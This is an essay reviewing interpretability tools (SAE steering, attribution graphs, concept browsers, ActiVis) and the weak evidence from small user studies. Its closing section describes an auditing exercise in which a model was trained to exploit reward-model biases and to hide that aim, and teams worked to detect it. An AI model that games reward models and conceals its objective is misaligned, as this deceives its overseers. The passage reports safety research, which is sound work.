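Steering tests what a feature does by changing the model and observing the result. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, found that testing one strength is not enough. They steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with a feature whose top passages were the kind of disclaimers an AI system gives about itself. Without steering, the model gave disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. At a high positive strength, it gave none. At strengths in between, it instead wrote in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, although only a minority of those texts were fully coherent. A user who tried only one strength could have confirmed or rejected the feature's label, depending on which strength they chose.

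A user who suppresses one feature and sees no change might also wrongly conclude that the feature does nothing. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen chose three features that all seemed to push the same model towards philosophical language. When they suppressed any one of them, the model could still write recipes and explain how to change a tyre. When they suppressed all three, its recipes and instructions stayed grammatical but had placeholder words where the content should be. This fault appeared in 7 of 72 texts, compared with 6 of 2,400 when they used random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount.

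A feature that detects a concept well may be poor at producing it. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to find the best feature for each of 20 concepts among 131,072 candidates in Gemma-2-9B-IT. Instead of searching labels, the agents wrote their own test sentences and looked at which features were active. The researchers used Neuronpedia to help choose reference features for comparison.

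| Measure | Best agent | Reference features |
|---|---|---|
| Telling texts about the concept from other texts | 92.9 | 98.9 |
| Steering the model towards the concept | 31.5 | 57.8 |
| Overall, including a third measure | 65.8 | 85.6 |

To evaluate steering, a language model rated how much each text was about the concept, from 0 to 4. Steering with the reference features raised the rating about 2.3 points above both unsteered text and text steered in a random direction, while the best agent's features raised it about 1.3 points. So a user who has confirmed which texts activate a feature still has to test how it affects the model's writing.

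### SAEfarer: features and a classifier's mistakes

Kerrigan and colleagues used the same kind of feature to study why a text classifier makes mistakes. Their tool, SAEfarer, runs inside a programming notebook. For each feature, it collects the texts that activate the feature and tabulates the classifier's predictions for them. Users can then rank the features by a type of error they choose, such as labeling science articles as business.

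Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability each spent 30 minutes using the tool to explore a classifier of news articles, during a two-hour video call. They gave the tool an average score of 79 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which counts as "good". They complained that it showed only a few words around each activating token, so when a feature was associated with many errors, they could not tell whether the classifier was wrong or the articles were mislabeled. Some also found features that made no sense, and one said that the tool "will be limited by the quality of the SAEs".

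Like ConceptExtract's confusion matrices, SAEfarer's rankings show only that a feature and an error occur together, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. They report no discovery that participants confirmed by changing the model or its input.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, published a method for graphing how a model gets from a question to an answer, which a list of features does not show. They call the results attribution graphs, but unlike Summit's graphs of the same name, each one covers a single prompt and ends at the model's next token. The nodes are features that were active on the prompt, and the lines show how much each feature contributed to later features and to the answer. The features come from transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but are trained to imitate what part of a layer computes instead of to reproduce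 its activations.

A well-known example uses a prompt about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the graph for Gemma-2-2b, features for Dallas excite features for Texas, which help excite features that make the model output "Austin". The graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, so the model uses a shortcut as well as the two-step route.

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced tools that let anyone draw such graphs for open models and explore them on Neuronpedia. By August 2025, the site also let users steer the features in a graph (Lin, *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, 2025). That month, *The Circuits Research Landscape* (Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) reported that people had generated more than 7,000 graphs there. This count shows interest in the method, but it doesn't measure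 how many of the graphs taught anyone something.

Lindsey and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind and other organisations, give better evidence by describing what researchers did. Hanna and Mueller used the method on a small Llama model and found features that track where a clause ends. They tested whether these features affect the model's output by altering them, and the model continued ambiguous sentences differently. Researchers at Goodfire examined how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Some features favoured larger numbers, as expected, but another favoured even numbers after an odd one, which doesn't help with the task.

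One graph shows how the model added 57 and 39, but not how it adds in general. The transcoders also fail to reproduce some of the model's activations, and in many graphs these gaps hide the important steps. To interpret a graph, the user has to sort its features into groups with a common meaning, which can take a researcher one to two hours, according to *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026).

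Patel and colleagues had GPT-5 mini do the sorting. It found the group for the middle step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Strengthening these groups made the right answer more likely, and suppressing them made it less likely. The researchers then generated graphs for 1,000 Wikipedia snippets, had a language model choose the ten most interesting, and judged two of those worth reporting. One of these snippets described a highway that begins to follow "the North", and the model's next word was "Fork". Features for rivers were already active, although the snippet mentioned no water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River". They suggest that the model was planning ahead, but they describe no steering test for this graph.

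## What was discovered, and by whom

Most of the discoveries described so far came from the people who built the tools. The table lists the main discoveries, who found each one, whether it was already known, whether anyone tested it with an intervention, and whether anyone changed a model or dataset as a result. An intervention here means changing the input, the network or its training and measuring the effect.

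| Tool | Discovery | Found by | Known before? | Tested by an intervention? | Model or data changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Atlas | A baseball can turn "grey whale" into "great white shark" | Tool's authors | Apparently not | Yes, pasted patches | No |
| Concept atlas | A watermark supports the class "safe" | Tool's authors | Unclear | Yes, channels switched off | No |
| SemanticLens | A skin cancer network responds to red skin, plasters and rulers | Tool's authors | Yes, for similar marks | Yes, neurons removed and network retrained | Yes, as an experiment |
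| Summit | People detectors feature in "tench" | Tool's authors | Reported in the same month | No | No |
| Summit | Five channels are active whatever the photograph shows | Tool's authors | Unclear | No | Only Summit's graphs |
| Bluff | An attack on snake photographs excites channels for blue things | Tool's authors | Unclear | Partly, through the attack | No |
| NeuroCartography | One curve detector leads to others | Tool's authors | Partly | No | No |
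| NeuroCartography | Watermark neurons lie far from the rest | Tool's authors | Unclear | No | No |
| ConceptEvo | A badly trained network loses its concepts | Tool's authors | They built in the cause | Yes, faulty training | No |
| CAN | Networks trained on different objects differ in their underwater concepts | Tool's authors | They built in the difference | No | No |
| NeuroInspect | A flower classifier has a watermark neuron for sweet peas | Tool's authors | Unclear | Yes, last layer retrained | Yes, as an experiment |
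| ConceptExtract | Human faces count towards "tench" | Tool's authors | Yes | No | No |
| ConceptExtract | A network misses obstacles in shadow | Tool's authors | Partly | Yes, artificial shadows | Yes, as an experiment |
| ConceptExplainer | Some "tiger cats" are tigers | Tool's authors, then two participants | The general problem, yes | Not needed, the photographs show it | No |
| ConceptViz | A "plant" feature is also active on factories | One of two experts, perhaps from the team | Not in the feature's label | Partly, test sentences and steering | No |
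| Concept Explorer | A family of punctuation features includes one for dashes | Tool's authors | Unclear | No | No |
| Attribution graphs | A GPT-2 feature favours even numbers after an odd one | Researchers at Goodfire | Unclear | Not reported | No |
| ActiVis | Some neurons in a text classifier are never active | A data scientist, on a model from work | New to the user | No | Planned, outcome not reported |

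"Unclear" appears often because showing that a discovery is new requires a search for earlier reports. In the three rows where a network changed, the tool's authors retrained the network for their paper. Discoveries by other people were largely untested.

### Confirming something known

Some rows report findings that were already known. Park and colleagues started from a curve detector that other researchers had documented. CAN's first check compared an early layer with a late one, and its makers expected colours in the early layer and objects in the late one. Because the right answer was known in advance, these cases show that a tool can display a real pattern.

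But a confirmation comes from someone who knew where to look, so it doesn't show whether a person without that knowledge would find the pattern, or how many false patterns they would find first.

A new discovery shows more about the tool's value, but it needs more support because no earlier evidence backs it. The baseball is the strongest case in the table because Carter and colleagues noticed an odd icon, predicted how the network would fail, and then produced the failure. Marcílio-Jr and Eler's case is among the weakest. They describe their rare concepts as hard to find with existing workflows but do not report trying to find them that way.

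Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, describe a more careful way to check suspected blindspots, which are groups of similar images on which a network does much worse than on the rest. A person first writes down what the suspected group has in common. Then someone collects new images that fit the description and measures the network's accuracy on them. New images are needed because a group picked out for its errors will always show low accuracy. If a network recognises 90% of photographs of zebras with people, a search that returns only the other 10% would suggest that it recognises none.

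They also looked for something new themselves, asking a colleague to choose an ImageNet class so that they could not pick one they already knew to be faulty. The colleague chose "library". A flat map of the class's photographs, coloured by the network's confidence, showed that the network was less sure about the outsides of libraries and about single bookshelves. The lower confidence on bookshelves may be a labelling problem, because "bookcase" is a separate class. They did not report accuracy on new photographs for this class, so the discovery rests only on their reading of the map.

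### Tench and human hands

Hohman and colleagues presented the people detectors that Summit showed for the tench as surprising. In the same month, April 2019, Brendel and Bethge's *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* reported almost the same finding from a different kind of network.

Brendel and Bethge's network, BagNet, is a variant of the classifier ResNet-50 that processes a photograph only as small patches. It scores each patch for every class and averages the scores, ignoring where the patches lie. With patches 33 pixels wide, the right class was among its five most likely answers for 87.6% of images. The patches with the most evidence for "tench", a fish, often showed fingers against a greenish background. Brendel and Bethge looked at the photographs and found that people typically hold the fish up like a trophy.

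Because BagNet only averages its patch scores, anyone can compute exactly what each patch contributed. Suppose a photograph has four patches, and their scores for "tench" are 9 for fingers, 3 for scales, and 0 for each of two patches of grass. The average is 3, and the fingers supply three quarters of it. These scores are stronger evidence than a Summit graph because they show that fingers raise the score for the class, which the graph can't show, but they are evidence only about BagNet.

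InceptionV1 and BagNet both link hands to tench, which suggests that the cause lies in the ImageNet photographs used to train them. InceptionV1 combines information from across the whole picture, while BagNet cannot relate one part of the picture to another, so a link produced by a peculiarity of one design would probably not appear in the other. ConceptExtract's result for a third network, ResNet-101, also supports this explanation.

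The three networks are not fully independent evidence, because all are convolutional networks trained to sort photographs into the same 1,000 classes, and BagNet and ResNet-101 are closely related. Later work widened the comparison with a different method, which changes a photograph of something else as little as possible until the network classifies it as a tench. In *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022), some of the changed pictures gained human fingers or even faces.

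*Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) again reports hands and faces for tench. It also compares networks on the class "granny smith", a kind of apple. One network had learned to associate text with the apples, probably because of watermarks. The text did not appear for two others, Swin and ConvNeXt, which were first trained on a larger collection of photographs. The paper suggests that the extra photographs may have weakened this association, but calls for more analysis because the networks also differ in design.

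*SpurLens* (2025) looked for misleading cues in five models that handle both images and text and that learned mostly from other pictures. For tench, the strongest cues were a net, a dock, a fishing rod and, for two of the models, reeds. The absence of hands fits an explanation based on the training photographs, but GPT-4 had proposed the 32 candidate cues for each class, and hands may not have been on the list.

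People in the picture can also cause mistakes. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) tested two networks on only the fish photographs in which a separate detector had found a person, so the presence of a person no longer helped to tell one fish from another. One network's accuracy dropped below 80%, and the other's was only 75.6%. In more than 70% of their errors, the networks' answer was one of the six fish classes that had the most people in the original photographs, including tench.

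This does not mean that a network needs hands to recognise a tench. Plumb and colleagues retested the Summit finding on an ImageNet classifier with new photographs from Google Images:

| Tench photographs | Recognised |
|---|---|
| Held by a person | 40 of 40 |
| In a net | 39 of 40 |
| Underwater | 35 of 40 |

They conclude that "tench without people" is too broad a description of the weakness, because the network does about as well when the fish is in a net. Even underwater, it was right seven times out of eight. The sample is also small, and even if held and underwater fish were equally easy to recognise, all five errors would fall in one of the two groups about one time in 18. Murky water could explain the remaining difference as well as the absence of hands could.

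### Tigers among the tiger cats

Researchers had found many wrong labels in ImageNet before Huang and colleagues published ConceptExplainer in April 2022. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) describes a study of 10,000 images. For 150 of them, no annotator thought the picture contained what its label named.

*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) gives a much higher figure. Software flagged suspicious labels in ImageNet's validation set, and online workers checked them and found that about 6% of the set's labels were wrong. Experts then examined a sample of the images that the software had not flagged and judged about 16% of their labels wrong. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so they add about 14 percentage points, for a total near 20%. The first study's figure is lower partly because it counted only labels that every annotator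 rejected.

Wrong labels are a particular problem in the animal images. *Bugs in the Data* (2022), an audit that appeared a few months after ConceptExplainer, found that 12.3% of the wildlife images had the wrong label. Only 2 of the 50 black-footed ferret images were labeled correctly. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) also reports a high share of wrong labels for this ferret and for the weasel, mink and polecat, in both the training and the validation images. Most of these errors confuse the four animals with one another. Ambiguous names also cause errors. In *Bugs in the Data*, 92% of the kit fox images showed young foxes of other species, because "kit" is also a word for a young fox.

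The name "tiger cat" can cause the same confusion. According to *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, people gathered ImageNet's pictures by searching image databases for the class names, so an ambiguous name brings in the wrong pictures. The paper found leopard lacewings, which are butterflies, in the class for lacewings, a different kind of insect. It also found cars and buses in "passenger car", a class meant for railway carriages.

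It is less clear whether the discovery of tigers in the "tiger cat" class was new in April 2022. An automatic search for weaknesses, published in 2021, had already found a large rise in errors for this class, but according to Plumb and colleagues, it attributed the errors to photographs that were not close-ups of the animal's face. Later reports, including *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, do mention the tigers. That paper calls the class's training set "completely broken" because of them.

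Huang and colleagues may have been among the first to describe this fault in print. Other people had probably noticed it without writing about it, since anyone who opened a folder of the class's photographs could see it. The researchers already knew about the fault when the two participants in the user study discovered it.

The fault has since become a convenient check for new tools. With *ChannelExplorer*, researchers plotted 50 "tiger cat" images by their activations and saw two clusters in the late layers, one of which contained tigers. This only confirmed what several papers had already reported, though a tool that failed to separate such different animals would be suspect.

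People can find wrong labels without a concept display, because these labels pile up among a network's apparent errors. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) studies ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that networks often misclassify, and estimates that 36% to 44% of its labels are wrong, depending on the method. In ImageNet-A, another set of difficult images, two judges agreed that the label was wrong for only 4% of a sample, so the effect depends on how the collection is built.

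In the scenario, ConceptExplainer added a clue by showing that the concept with the most negative influence on "tiger cat" was a pattern of tiger stripes. Huang and colleagues explain that the tigers in the mislabelled photographs are small, so the network hardly detects their stripes. A simpler explanation is that ImageNet has a separate class for tigers, so a network that has learned that class well should lower its "tiger cat" score when it detects tiger stripes.

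### ActiVis at Facebook

*ActiVis* (Kahng, Andrews and colleagues, 2017) is the clearest report of developers exploring their own models, and its tool is the oldest in the table. The team began building it at Facebook in April 2016. Kahng and the team's senior academic, Duen Horng Chau, came from Georgia Tech, where Chau later worked on Summit.

Over twelve months, the team held design sessions with more than 15 of the company's engineers, researchers and data scientists, who said they usually checked a model by following single examples they knew well or by comparing groups of examples, such as all articles on one topic. They often kept their own test cases, such as the sentence "Let's take a cab", which a model should recognise as a request for transport.

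The team changed the design several times in response to the sessions. The first version showed the activations of one example at a time, so users could not compare examples. The second showed every layer at once and overwhelmed them. When one researcher asked for more detail than averages gave, the team tried adding summary statistics for each neuron, but others warned that these could mislead. The team added a t-SNE map of the examples instead.

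The final version opens with a diagram of the model's operations. Clicking a layer opens a table with a column for each neuron and a row for each example or group of examples. Darker dots mean stronger activation, and a group's row shows averages. Suppose three questions activate two neurons at (4, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 6), and only the first two contain the word "where". The row for "where" is then (3, 0), which suggests the first neuron responds to such questions. The computation takes about as long as testing the model, so it also works for the very large datasets that Facebook uses.

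ActiVis shows neurons but does not name concepts. Users supply the meaning by choosing the groups, much as TCAV users choose the concepts to test.

The team installed ActiVis on FBLearner Flow, Facebook's internal platform for training models. Once a developer added three function calls to a model's code, anyone who trained the model through the platform got a link to the display.

Kahng and colleagues then watched three employees use ActiVis on text classifiers from their own work. Each session lasted an hour, of which the first 20 minutes went on questions about their work and an introduction to the tool. They then thought aloud as they worked. The paper gives them invented names:

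- **Bob**, a software engineer, used the diagram to find out where his model pads short texts to a standard length. He also saw that some words he expected to matter hardly activated the layer he was studying.
- **Carol**, a data scientist, found that some texts with very different content produced similar activations and that some neurons were never active. She suspected that different training settings would improve the model and decided to change them.
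- **Dave**, a newer engineer who prepared training data, valued being able to check the model with his own test cases.

Developers made these discoveries about models they cared about, and the other tools' papers report hardly any of this kind. The discoveries are modest, though. Nobody had tested Carol's explanation when the session ended, and the paper does not report whether her new settings helped. Never-active neurons may mean that a model is larger than it needs to be. If so, removing them would save computation but not make the model more accurate.

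The paper includes a usage scenario in which Alice, a research scientist, sees that many neurons in a ranking model are inactive, trains smaller versions, and gets better results from some of them. The team wrote the scenario after talking to several researchers and engineers, so it does not record what one person did. It contains no accuracy figures.

### Use after the papers appeared

ActiVis was available to developers on Facebook's platform, but Kahng and colleagues do not say how many people opened it or how often they returned. They planned a long-term study of how it affected model training at the company. In 2020, Hohman and colleagues were also still planning long-term studies of Summit, to find out whether it would prompt researchers to collect more data for poorly represented classes.

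The evaluations of the other tools were no closer to regular use. The expert consulted about ConceptExtract had worked on self-driving cars but only watched a demonstration. The 12 students who tried ConceptViz used it on a small open model that Li and colleagues had prepared. Researchers who draw attribution graphs on Neuronpedia also study open models, usually ones they did not build.

There is little direct evidence of developers using one of these tools on their own models, and it comes mainly from three one-hour sessions at one company. But companies have few reasons to publish how they debug their products, so the lack of reports does not show that developers avoid such tools. A company that runs one on its own platform could largely settle whether developers use it and benefit from it by checking its records for how often they opened the display before changing a model, and whether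 the changed model did better.

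## What small expert studies can and cannot show

Studies with ten or fewer users, like those of ActiVis and ConceptExplainer, are normal in visual analytics, but researchers disagree about how much they prove.

### The evidence in 52 papers

Subramonyam and Hullman started their survey with 414 papers on visual tools for machine learning. They kept the 76 that presented an interactive display, explained how it could help people change a model, stated design goals and included some evaluation. From these they sampled 52, including the papers on ActiVis, Summit, NeuroCartography and ConceptExplainer, and spent two to three hours on each. Because they excluded papers without any evaluation, the field as a whole probably did worse than their figures suggest.

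| Kind of evidence | Papers, out of 52 |
|---|---|
| A worked case, with real or invented users | 52 |
| Users' opinions, from interviews or ratings | 34 (65%) |
| The authors' inspection of what the display shows | 16 (31%) |
| Measured performance of an algorithm | 10 (19%) |
| Measured performance of users | 8 (15%) |

Of the eight papers that measured users, most recorded how quickly or accurately people completed assigned tasks, or scored the results of a session, but a few reported only usage figures such as page views. For the other papers, readers mostly had to trust an expert's judgement that an insight was correct or useful.

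Subramonyam and Hullman also recorded what people did with the insights they gained. In 27 papers, someone took a real action, such as correcting labels or changing a network's layers. An expert did so in 15, and only the authors did in the other 12. Another 15 papers described possible actions, and 10 described none.

Only 19 of the 52 described or quantified the effect of an action, usually as a change in accuracy or error. So at most 15 papers can show that an expert used the tool, changed something and got a known result, and probably fewer, because some of the reported effects came from the authors' own changes.

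### Claims that outrun the evidence

One good example is enough to show that a tool can help someone, but showing that it usually helps requires many cases and a comparison with what experts would do without it. Most of the 52 papers offered one to three examples, and Subramonyam and Hullman object that many then drew general conclusions about the value of human insight in machine learning.

Many of the examples also came from long-studied datasets. Nine papers used ImageNet, seven used CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Tool builders who already know what a dataset contains can adjust a display until the known patterns appear, without finding out whether it would reveal anything else. Some teams presented it as a success when their tool showed a pattern that earlier papers had reported.

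Summit's example of two bears shows how a tentative interpretation can later be reported as fact. Hohman and colleagues wrote that the network appears to tell the bears apart by colour. Subramonyam and Hullman, who are critical of such examples, describe the analyst as verifying this, although nobody had tested it.

Several teams asked the same few experts to help design a tool and then to evaluate it. An expert who requested a feature will probably like it, and has had months to learn where everything is. A new user has neither advantage, so the evaluation is weak evidence of how well that person would do with the tool.

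Authors also rarely report how many attempts they needed to find their examples. Suppose a tool produces a striking example by luck in one attempt out of ten. After 20 attempts, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Readers who see only the chosen example can't tell whether it took one attempt or 20. Comparisons made with the Activation Atlas have the same problem.

Subramonyam and Hullman ask authors to report how long people need to learn a tool, where users got confused or failed, how the model performed before and after a change, and how much work it took to find the published examples. They call these proposals tentative because they had not tested them. Huang and colleagues already did part of this by reporting participants' complaints about ConceptExplainer.

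### Six participants

*A Survey of Human-Centered Evaluations in Human-Centered Machine Learning* (Sperrle, El-Assady and colleagues, 2021) examined 71 evaluations from 67 papers published between 2012 and 2020 and reached similar conclusions. Chau, of the ActiVis and Summit teams, co-wrote the survey, so the criticism comes from inside the field.

Sperrle and colleagues excluded papers whose only evidence was a scenario by the tool's developers. Even so, the median study had six participants. The mean was 16 because a few studies were much larger, with up to 199 people. Most studies (65%) collected only qualitative feedback, such as interview comments, while 9% collected only measurements and 26% collected both. Two of the 71 studies followed their users over a long period.

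Many papers also tested something other than what they set out to improve. Sperrle and colleagues coded the papers and found 21, including the one on ActiVis, that gave a model's interpretability as a reason for their work but did not measure it. Ten papers measured it. Interpretability has no agreed definition, which makes it easy to leave out of a test.

### The case for small studies

For *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2022) asked 24 researchers which criticisms reviewers had made of their systems, and sorted 257 examples into 36 types. They then asked 17 researchers how to answer each type. The researchers build such systems themselves and so have an interest in defending them, but they conceded a good deal.

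The main defence of small expert studies is that they suit the purpose of the research. Many of these projects are design studies, in which researchers choose a real problem that particular experts face, build a tool for it, check that the tool solves the problem, and record lessons for other designers. Some interviewees said that their systems were never meant to be general. Studying a few experts at work on their own data also keeps the setting realistic, whereas a laboratory experiment usually has to simplify it.

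Subramonyam and Hullman accept this defence for papers presented as exploratory. They object when authors report a design study as if it were a controlled comparison.

Small expert studies are worthwhile when they are realistic. Among the concept tools, ActiVis has the most realistic study, because its users tried it on models from their own work. Summit and Concept Explorer used examples their authors chose from public models, so they lack this realism.

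Wu and colleagues also counted the evaluation methods in 30 papers on visual analytics systems from the 2021 IEEE VIS conference. Twenty-two papers reported observing people using the tool, with 4.7 participants on average. Twelve included usage scenarios, which some authors called case studies. Only three reported controlled experiments, with 18 participants on average. Two interviewees said that a usage scenario is not an evaluation.

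The interviewees agreed that controlled experiments are convincing, and gave practical reasons why they are rare. Many fields have no comparable tool to use as a baseline, standard tasks are missing, and other teams often keep their code private. Two interviewees suggested workarounds, such as comparing the full system with an early prototype or with a version that lacks one component.

The lack of a baseline is a weaker excuse for concept browsers, because a team could compare them with existing methods. People already look for faults in image classifiers with a confusion matrix and a folder of misclassified photographs, and anyone who studies a language model can talk to it and search its training text.

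Experts are also scarce. Sperrle and colleagues point out that researchers can't test a tool for specialists with as many people as a tool for the public. They suggest testing separate parts with other people, as Park and colleagues did with NeuroCartography's groups, but warn against assuming that the results hold for experts. Pathologists are hard to recruit, but the shortage of experts explains much less about the small studies of ConceptExplainer and ConceptViz, because almost all of their participants were computer science students.

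### The 2026 survey

Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) are much more positive in *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*. They write that their survey of over 200 papers provides "unequivocal evidence" for the merits of visual analytics in machine learning. They gathered 255 papers from IEEE VIS conferences between 2016 and 2025 and coded the 184 that met their criteria.

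| What the paper reports | Share of the 184 papers |
|---|---|
| Someone took a concrete action in the tool | 60.3% |
| Someone took an action outside the tool, for example by editing code | 12.5% |
| The authors only imagined an action | 12.0% |
| No action | 15.2% |

In these counts, authors often report people acting on what they see, most commonly by changing training settings. The coding seems reliable, since pairs of coders agreed on 94% of their decisions in a subset of 41 papers. But none of the 24 categories records whether an action improved the model, how the authors tested the tool, or what people would have done without the tool.

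Xing and colleagues base their case for the tools mainly on information theory. They treat model development as a search through an enormous number of possible models, where each change to a setting, the training data or the input features redirects the search. To choose good changes, developers need information about how training is going. A few summary statistics leave out almost all of that information, and the raw data takes far too long to read. A chart keeps more information than the statistics and takes about as much effort to read.

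A single accuracy figure or a 100-cell confusion matrix can summarize a classifier's results on 10,000 test images in ten classes. Unlike the accuracy figure, the matrix shows which classes the classifier mixes up, and it takes far less time to read than 10,000 individual predictions.

This is a good reason to expect charts to help developers more than a single number would. But it applies equally to a plain confusion matrix, so it doesn't show that an elaborate browser is worth building. It also depends on people reading the display correctly. The data scientists who tried Gamut were eager to trust its explanations, and a developer who misreads a chart may search in the wrong direction with more confidence.

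The sample is also biased towards success. All of these papers passed review at a conference where, according to Wu and colleagues' interviewees, reviewers object if a tool's insights are doubtful or not new, so tools that revealed nothing probably did not get published.

Tools such as Summit, which people use to understand a network rather than change it, probably belong with the 28 papers that report no action. Xing and colleagues write that it remains unclear how such understanding leads to improvements.

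### What a handful of users can show

Small studies are good at finding faults in an interface. Suppose that a confusing button stops 40% of users. The chance that all three users in a study get past it is 0.6³, or about 22%, so the researchers have a 78% chance of seeing the fault at least once. For rarer faults they need more people:

| Share of users stopped by the fault | Seen with 3 users | Seen with 6 users | Seen with 10 users |
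|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 78% | 95% | 99% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 40% |

One user is enough to show that a discovery is possible if someone can check it, as with the tigers found among the images labeled "tiger cat" in ConceptExplainer.

Estimating how often people succeed is harder with only a few participants. If three experts try a tool and all succeed, the study can rule out only true success rates below about 37%, at 95% confidence with a one-sided limit. At a rate of 37%, all three would still succeed about 5% of the time, because 0.37³ is about 0.05. Six successes out of six would rule out rates below about 61%, and ten out of ten would rule out rates below about 74%.

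These limits assume that the researchers drew their experts at random from the people who might use the tool. The researchers' colleagues, or experts who helped design it, are more likely to succeed than strangers, so the true success rate among strangers could be lower than the limit suggests. The experts might also have succeeded without the tool, and a study with one group can't test that.

Detecting a difference between two groups takes many more people. Suppose that 40% of experts find a model's fault with ordinary methods and 70% find it with a new browser. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting such a difference with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

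n = (1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)))² / (*q* − *p*)²

where *p* is 0.4, *q* is 0.7, and *m* is their average, 0.55. The two square roots are 0.704 and 0.671, so n is (1.379 + 0.565)² / 0.09, or about 42. The study would need 84 experts, while the median study in Sperrle and colleagues' survey had six participants.

The number of participants a study needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. If the browser raised success from 40% to 90%, about 14 people per group would be enough, but if it raised success only to 50%, the study would need almost 390 per group. A study of about 30 people should therefore be enough to detect a very large improvement in experts' work.

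With three people per group, even the most extreme result is weak evidence. If all three people with the tool succeed and all three without it fail, the difference could still be due to chance. If the tool made no difference, the three successes would be equally likely to fall in any of 20 arrangements among the six people. Two of those arrangements put all the successes in one group, so a result this extreme would occur by chance 10% of the time, which misses the usual 5% threshold. A study with four people per group could meet the threshold, but only if everyone in one group succeeded and everyone in the other failed. If the true success rates were 70% with the tool and 40% without it, such a result in the tool's favor would occur only about 3% of the time.

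Researchers need fewer experts if each one does one task with the tool and another without it. To detect the same rise from 40% to 70%, about 45 people in total would be enough if a person's two results were unrelated. If the tool helped some people and made nobody do worse, about 24 would be enough. The two tasks must be equally hard, and half of the experts should start with the tool so that practice does not favour either condition.

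### What a fair experiment would contain

A fair test of a concept browser would start with models in which the organisers have planted faults, as Achtibat and colleagues did with the black border. Some models should have no planted fault, so that the organisers can count false alarms. Someone other than the tool's developers should choose the tasks, because the developers know which classes make a good demonstration.

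The organisers would then recruit people from the tool's intended audience and randomly assign them to use either the browser or a good standard method, such as inspecting an image classifier's confusion matrix and misclassified photographs. Both groups need equal time and training. If only the browser group received a tutorial, any advantage might come from the tutorial.

Participants would write down what they thought was wrong with each model and predict its answers for new inputs. Graders who did not know which method each person had used would score both. The organisers should choose the main measure and the number of participants in advance. They should also record how confident people were, because the workers in Kim and colleagues' caption test were often very confident and wrong.

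Sperrle and colleagues describe several studies that used parts of this design. In three related studies of topic models, which group documents by subject, experts refined a model with a visual tool. Independent annotators then rated the refined and unrefined results without knowing which was which. In another study, people judged the quality of classifiers faster with a new display than with an interactive confusion matrix.

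One experiment compared how pathologists searched for images with and without concepts. Each pathologist looked for images similar to a tissue sample using two tools, a conventional search tool and one that let them refine the search with concepts they chose. The researchers balanced the order in which the pathologists used the tools. To make the task as hard as real work, they selected images on which earlier diagnoses had conflicted. They measured the pathologists' experience with six rating questions and collected comments. The tool used concepts to help people find images, so the experiment did not test whether concepts help people understand a network.

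### Four teams and a hidden objective

An exercise at Anthropic came closer to testing a feature browser with experts. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it.

The objective concerned reward models, which are networks that imitate people's ratings of answers and that developers use to train language models. Marks and colleagues first trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents that described 52 odd preferences of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, even where it does not belong. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these preferences. It also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward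 models would rate highly. They also trained it to hide this aim.

The teams knew nothing about the training. Three received the model's weights and its training data, in which about one document in 10,000 was invented. The fourth could only send the model messages and read its replies. The organisers measured how long each team took to discover that the model knew about the odd preferences.

| Team | Access | Sparse autoencoders | Discovered it? | Hours elapsed | Researcher-hours |
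|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Allowed | Yes | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Allowed | Yes | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data | Not allowed | Yes | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Not available | No | More than 14 | More than 70 |

Team 1's success came from one researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours and looked at the features most active on it. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one that responded to the invented documents.

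Team 3 had no features to browse. Its members wrote the start of the model's reply as a private note about things it should not mention, and had the model continue it. Among hundreds of continuations, they noticed references to reward models and to an Oxford study. They planned to search the training data for these terms, but first found an invented document by searching for two names from the data.

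The fastest team used sparse autoencoders, but the exercise does not show that they were the reason for its speed. All three teams with access to the data succeeded, and Team 3 needed less time than Team 2, even though Team 2 had sparse autoencoders and Team 3 did not. The teams also differed in size and experience, and Team 4's members came from outside Anthropic.

How Team 1 was formed weakens the comparison further. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders. On the first morning, one member in New York found the answer in 90 minutes, before most of the team's Californian members were awake. The organisers then split the team, putting this person and anyone who had seen the solution in Team 1 and everyone else in Team 2. Team 1's time is therefore the fastest result from a larger group, not the typical result of a team with sparse autoencoders.

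Marks and colleagues later tested a much simpler method, using a small open model to search the training data for documents similar in meaning to Team 1's sentence. An invented document came 20th in the results, so a person could have found it in minutes without a sparse autoencoder.

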